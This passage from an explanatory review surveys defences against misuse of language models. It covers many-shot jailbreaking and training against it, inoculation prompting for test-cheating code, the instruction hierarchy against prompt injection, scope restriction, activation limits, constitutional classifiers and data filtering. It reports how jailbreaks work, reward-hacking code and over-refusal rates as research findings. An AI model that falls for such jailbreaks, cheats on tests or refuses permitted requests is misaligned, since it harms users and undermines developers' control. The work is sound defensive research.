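Raising the intercept is roughly like lowering a prior, and flattening the slope is like making each demonstration weaker evidence. Only flattening the slope changes how the required number of demonstrations grows.

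When Anil and colleagues trained models to refuse these prompts, the required number of demonstrations rose but the scaling law stayed the same. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), the training only delayed the harmful replies. We would expect this from Wolf and colleagues' theorem if training lowers the weight of bad behaviour without removing it. Increasing model size didn't help either, since larger models often needed fewer demonstrations.

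Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it on about 4,000 examples. Some contained a long series of demonstrations in which an assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user, followed by a proper reply to the last message. They rewarded the model only for predicting that last reply. The others were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included so that the model would still talk normally and learn from harmless demonstrations.

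This training flattened the slope. For insults, it went from −0.013 to 0.001, so additional demonstrations no longer made an insult more likely. With the longest prompts tested, which had 28 or 48 demonstrations, the share of appropriate replies was 3% to 79% before the training, depending on the dataset, and 96% to 100% after it. On one set of harmful questions, the slope became flatter but didn't reach zero. The researchers project that harmful replies to those questions would return at about 256 demonstrations, about four times as much text as fits in the model's context window.

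Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to their training data, which presented the fake conversations in varied formats. Without that variety, the model did not generalise beyond its training examples. Their result shows that training can change the slope, but they used one small model and short prompts, whereas Anil and colleagues had tested larger models with hundreds of demonstrations. The same method may not work on a large model with a long context.

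The drawbacks were small. The trained model wrongly refused fewer harmless requests than before, and it learned a new task from demonstrations equally well. The second result matters because a model could also resist harmful demonstrations by ignoring all demonstrations, which would make it much less useful. The main drawback appeared in long, friendly conversations. When two language models compared replies side by side, they chose the original model's reply 53% of the time and the trained model's about 20%, apparently because of its style.

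However, a flat slope isn't enough to show that a model is safe. The researchers also tried training the model to predict the fake assistant's harmful replies, on the theory that this would teach it to distinguish that assistant from itself. The slope flattened, but they abandoned the method because the model might have been learning the bad behaviour.

### Inoculation prompting

Training can also teach a model bad behaviour by accident, for instance when some of the example programs cheat on their tests. In inoculation prompting, the developer gives such examples an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model.

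Under the persona account, asking for cheating could help prevent it because each training example favours the versions of the Assistant that would give that reply to that prompt. A program that cheats is evidence for a dishonest Assistant if the prompt doesn't mention cheating. But when the prompt asks for cheating, an honest but obedient Assistant might write the same program, so the example is weak evidence about honesty. Presenting insecure code as material for a security course had a similar effect.

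Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh, in *Research note on window shifting training*, tested the principle on a harmless trait, the length of answers. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers of various lengths, paired with prompts that asked for longer or shorter ones. The effect depended on the gap between the length requested and the length of the training answer. When the training answers were a quarter of the length their prompts would normally produce, the model's answers after training became about half as long. When the prompts asked for answers even shorter than those in the training data, the model's answers tended to get longer.

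Training on answers that contradict the prompt also made the model worse at following instructions. The researchers gave it prompts that asked for different lengths and measured how much the length of its answers varied, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio was 0.81 before training. It fell to 0.29 after training on fairly short answers to prompts that asked for very long ones, but was 0.82 after training on answers that matched the request. Inoculation uses prompts that agree with the data, so it may avoid most of this decline.

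In a second experiment, on programming problems with a faulty test case, the added instructions barely changed how often the trained model cheated. But all the training solutions in that experiment were honest, so it doesn't show whether inoculation protects a model trained on dishonest ones. Developers also need to know what is wrong with their data to use the method, since they have to name the problem in the prompt.

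### Counter-evidence in the prompt

A developer can also change the model's input instead of its weights. In 2024, Anthropic tried software that classifies and modifies a prompt before the model receives it. In one case, this cut the success rate of many-shot jailbreaking from 61% to 2%.

One could modify a suspicious prompt by adding a warning that the dialogues in it may be an attempt at manipulation. On the evidence-weighing view, the warning might add a fixed amount of evidence for a well-behaved assistant, which more demonstrations could outweigh, just as they could outweigh a lower prior. Or it might give the model a different explanation for the demonstrations, so that each one counts for less. Measuring the attack's success rate at several prompt lengths would show which effect is larger. A single pair of success rates, with and without the defence, can't show this, or how much of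 the improvement came from the classifier and how much from the added text.

Warnings are easy to add and need no training, but they may make a model too cautious, and Anthropic was still studying how its prompt changes affected the usefulness of its models. It noted that a strict limit on prompt length would prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but it preferred not to stop other users from submitting long documents.

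### Who may instruct the model

The same sentence can be an order, a quotation or a search result, and a model must distinguish between these uses. Post-training gives it some basis for doing so. As Ackerman and Panickssery explain, developers train models on system messages that are authoritative and never ask for anything bad. The Assistant's turns in training mostly show good conduct, while text from users and software tools can contain anything.

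In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to prioritise instructions by source. System messages come first, then users, then text from tools or web pages. In Bayesian terms, the training changes what the model takes a passage to be evidence of, so the model should treat an instruction in a web page as information about the page and carry on with the user's task.

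Results from 2026 support the idea but also show its limits. Marking harmful advice as untrusted in a system message stopped Gemini from continuing it. But a hierarchy can protect a model only if the model correctly identifies the source of each passage, and *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that a passage's style can mislead the model about its source.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested a simpler measure that doesn't rely on the model's judgment. Software removed the special markers for user and assistant turns from the user's input, so that fake dialogues looked less like real ones. Without extra training, Llama then replied appropriately to the longest series of harmful questions 99% to 100% of the time. For insults, the figure was only 27% or 46%, depending on the judge. The researchers suspect that Llama resisted partly because it is too weak to recognise a dialogue in an unfamiliar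 format. If so, the measure would help larger models less.

The hierarchy does not protect against the person at the top of it, such as a deployer whose system prompt asks for false health information.

### Restricting a model to its domain

A company that deploys a model for one purpose can tell it to refuse everything else. A shopping assistant that answers only questions about products has fewer ways to cause harm than one that discusses anything. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of restricting models like this, using models with up to 8 billion parameters.

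The simplest defence was a system prompt that names the permitted tasks and gives a fixed refusal for all others. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning and a form of preference training on examples of permitted and non-permitted requests. Another method, the probe, is a small network that uses the model's activations to determine whether the model is allowed to answer.

The last method, circuit breakers, trains the model to lose its train of thought on unwanted requests. Write r for the activations before training and r′ for those afterwards. Training minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

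‖r − r′‖² for permitted requests, and max(0, cos(r, r′)) for unwanted ones

The first term keeps the model's processing of permitted requests unchanged. The second pushes its processing of unwanted requests in a direction unrelated to the original one, which disrupts the answer.

The table shows results for Mistral-7B with six permitted types of task, including summarising and classifying text. "Familiar" requests were of types refused in the training examples, and "new" requests were of other types.

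| Method | Permitted requests refused | Familiar unwanted requests refused | New unwanted requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The system prompt let through many unwanted requests. It did even worse when the model was restricted to math and programming, where the model refused only 33% of the familiar unwanted requests. Fine-tuned models rarely refused permitted requests, but they were worse than models given the system prompt at refusing new kinds of unwanted request. They seem to have learned which examples to refuse rather than the general rule. In other tests, fine-tuning worked considerably better when the training examples were more varied.

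The probe was the strictest defence but refused almost a fifth of permitted requests. Circuit breakers were less consistent than they appear in the table, because training them for slightly more or less time could greatly change their performance. Mistral-7B is an old model, and newer assistants probably follow such system prompts better.

### Limits on activations

Another proposed defence acts on the model's activations while it writes. Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis is a direction that corresponds to how Assistant-like the current character is. Write v for this direction, scaled to length one, and A for the activations at a token. The value v·A then measures how far the model is along the axis. A developer could choose a minimum value τ and apply

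A′ = A + max(0, τ − v·A) × v

The formula moves the model back to exactly τ if it is below that minimum, and otherwise changes nothing. The prompt can still supply evidence for another character, but that evidence can no longer move the model beyond a set distance from the Assistant on this axis.

Ordinary activation steering often damages the generated text. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to stop many-shot jailbreaking by steering with directions meant to represent the model's recognition of its own text, or the difference between users and assistants. Each attempt either had no useful effect or also disrupted harmless prompts. Training the model with the directions in place worked no better than training alone. Limiting activations might cause less damage because it would change only unusual ones, but these failures show that a direction with the right meaning isn't enough.

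A limit could interfere with legitimate requests. A novelist who wants dialogue for a murderer is asking the model to move away from the Assistant, and the activations for that may look much like those for a harmful persona. The limit would probably also miss harm that fits the Assistant's manner, such as false medical advice given politely and with authority.

### Classifiers outside the model

Developers can also check the model's replies with a classifier, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If a prompt produces a harmful reply with probability h, and the classifier misses a share m of such replies, the user receives one with probability h × m. The classifier therefore helps even if the prompt has completely overcome the model's training.

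Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built such a system at Anthropic to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote a list, called a constitution, of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to write many examples of both, and the researchers trained two classifiers on them. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as the guarded model writes it and can stop it at any token.

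In an automated test with questions about chemical weapons, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. The system refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

The researchers also paid people to look for a universal jailbreak in an earlier prototype, meaning one strategy that works on most questions in a field. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions, and none of their 113 reports answered all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to accept. The best evidence of resistance to human attackers therefore comes from a different system than the low refusal rate. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, participants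 in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

Partial protection can still be useful if a dangerous project has many steps. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If someone needed 20 such answers and had an independent 60% chance of getting each, the chance of getting them all would be about 1 in 27,000. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation but call it only an illustration. The steps probably aren't independent, since a person who succeeds with one question is more likely to succeed with the next.

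They also compared the contributions of training and classifiers on a sample of the attackers' prompts. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both reduced it to 0.5%. This comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because the attackers had often reworded their questions to get past them, which could also make the questions harder for the model to recognise as harmful.

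### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the compute the system needs. They first replaced the prompt classifier with an "exchange" classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt, because a reply can look harmless without its context. They then added a first stage that uses less compute, checks every exchange, and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. The first stage can have many false alarms because the exchanges it flags are checked again before any are refused.

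In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations the model has already produced. For a 27-billion-parameter model, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system averages the probe's score with a separate classifier's score. The probe and the classifier make different mistakes, so combining them works better than combining two separate classifiers.

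| System | Extra computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is clear, with Anthropic putting the final overhead at roughly 1%. In the like-for-like comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The 87% drop in Anthropic's summary is larger because it compares the new rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 study.

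It is also hard to say how much stronger the final version is. At the first generation's rate of discovery, we would expect testers to find 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests. No one in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the final version, but outside experts found some for the two-stage version with substantial effort.

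Classifiers of this kind protect only models that a company runs itself. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without them.

### Filtering the training data

A prompt cannot select something the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents about biology that could be misused. They measured the result with multiple-choice questions on related topics that are harmless in themselves.

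Their filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list. About 92% of the documents were not flagged and needed no further review. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In the other version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored those it judged safe. It restored almost half of them, so the word list alone removes a lot of ordinary science. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

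The filtered models had much less knowledge of the target topics and did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. Further training on harmful material usually undoes existing safety training within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training meant to restore the knowledge. That makes filtering especially attractive for open-weight models, whose developers cannot control what happens after release.

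However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when the prompt contained it, for example from a search tool. Filtering removes facts but not the general ability to read a text and answer questions about it. Circuit breakers helped in these cases, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining them with filtering, though no combination they tested withstood every attack.

Filtering also has to happen before training, and a mistake is expensive to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to data quality as obstacles. According to the report, filtering also seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Developers can remove most documents about a branch of virology, but flattery and deception appear in all kinds of text, including novels and news reports.

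### Reduce, block or remove

Researchers disagree about which of these defences to rely on most. Those who favour removing knowledge from the model point out that the other defences leave it there. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research, describes the safety that models acquire through fine-tuning as fragile, which is one motive for filtering training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) argues that filtering is the safer option while safeguards added after training remain weak. It acknowledges that filtering is awkward for knowledge with both good and bad uses, where the concern is what a user can obtain rather than what the model has learned. It suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one.

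Blocking keeps valuable knowledge in the model. Sharma and colleagues want to deploy models with advanced scientific skills widely, and a model that knows no virology can't help a vaccine researcher. A company can also update a classifier when it discovers a new threat, without retraining the main model. However, the classifier has to run on every exchange, and it errs most often on legitimate questions close to the forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues found that their system's additional refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

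Training a model to reduce a behaviour adds little overhead once the model is finished, and anyone who copies the weights also gets the protection. It is also the only one of the three defences that suits general conduct. A model that has to recognise insults must keep some knowledge of them, and blocking every rude sentence would ruin a lot of fiction. But training only makes the behaviour less likely, so some prompts can still produce it, and people with access to the weights can undo the training.

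Much of this disagreement seems to come from people thinking about different models. For open weights, blocking isn't available, and removal has the best evidence. For a model behind a company's own service, classifiers have the best evidence against the most dangerous requests. A business that only rents a model can't choose removal, because filtering and safety training both require large datasets, computing power and access to the training process, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Developers can also combine methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers filtered out mainly explicit content and personal data, gave safety training to a separate copy of the model, and then taught that copy's behaviour to the final model. People still disagree about models that are both very capable and widely available, because the knowledge is very valuable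 and a failure would be very dangerous.

### What defences against false content lack

These defences work best when harmful content has a recognisable subject, which falsehood lacks. "Vaccines cause autism" and "Vaccines do not cause autism" have the same subject and nearly the same words, so a classifier trained to recognise topics would block both or neither. Separating them would require factual information, which the classifier would have to retrieve from an outside source for a claim about last week's news or an obscure statistic.

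Hackenburg and colleagues checked claims this way only after the conversations had ended. Doing so during a conversation would be slow, and small errors would add up. If a checker wrongly flagged 5% of true claims, a conversation with 25 true claims would have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm. Interrupting a conversation is practical for Anthropic's weapons classifiers because they rarely flag one.

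Filtering doesn't fit the problem either, because removing every document that mentions a medical myth would also remove the corrections, leaving a model that couldn't recognise the myth when a user brought it up. The prompt also supplies the false premise, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering failed when the prompt supplied the content. The instruction hierarchy helps when a false claim comes from a web page, but not when the deployer orders the deception. Restricting a chatbot to health questions doesn't prevent it from answering them falsely.

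The remaining defences are training and prompts that encourage a model to check the claims it is given. Both have worked on the drug names, where the model could already answer correctly. But the models that Chen and colleagues trained to reject false premises also failed to comply with some valid requests. Tests of these defences therefore need to count the true and useful answers a model still gives as well as the false ones it avoids, because otherwise a model that answered nothing would get the best score.
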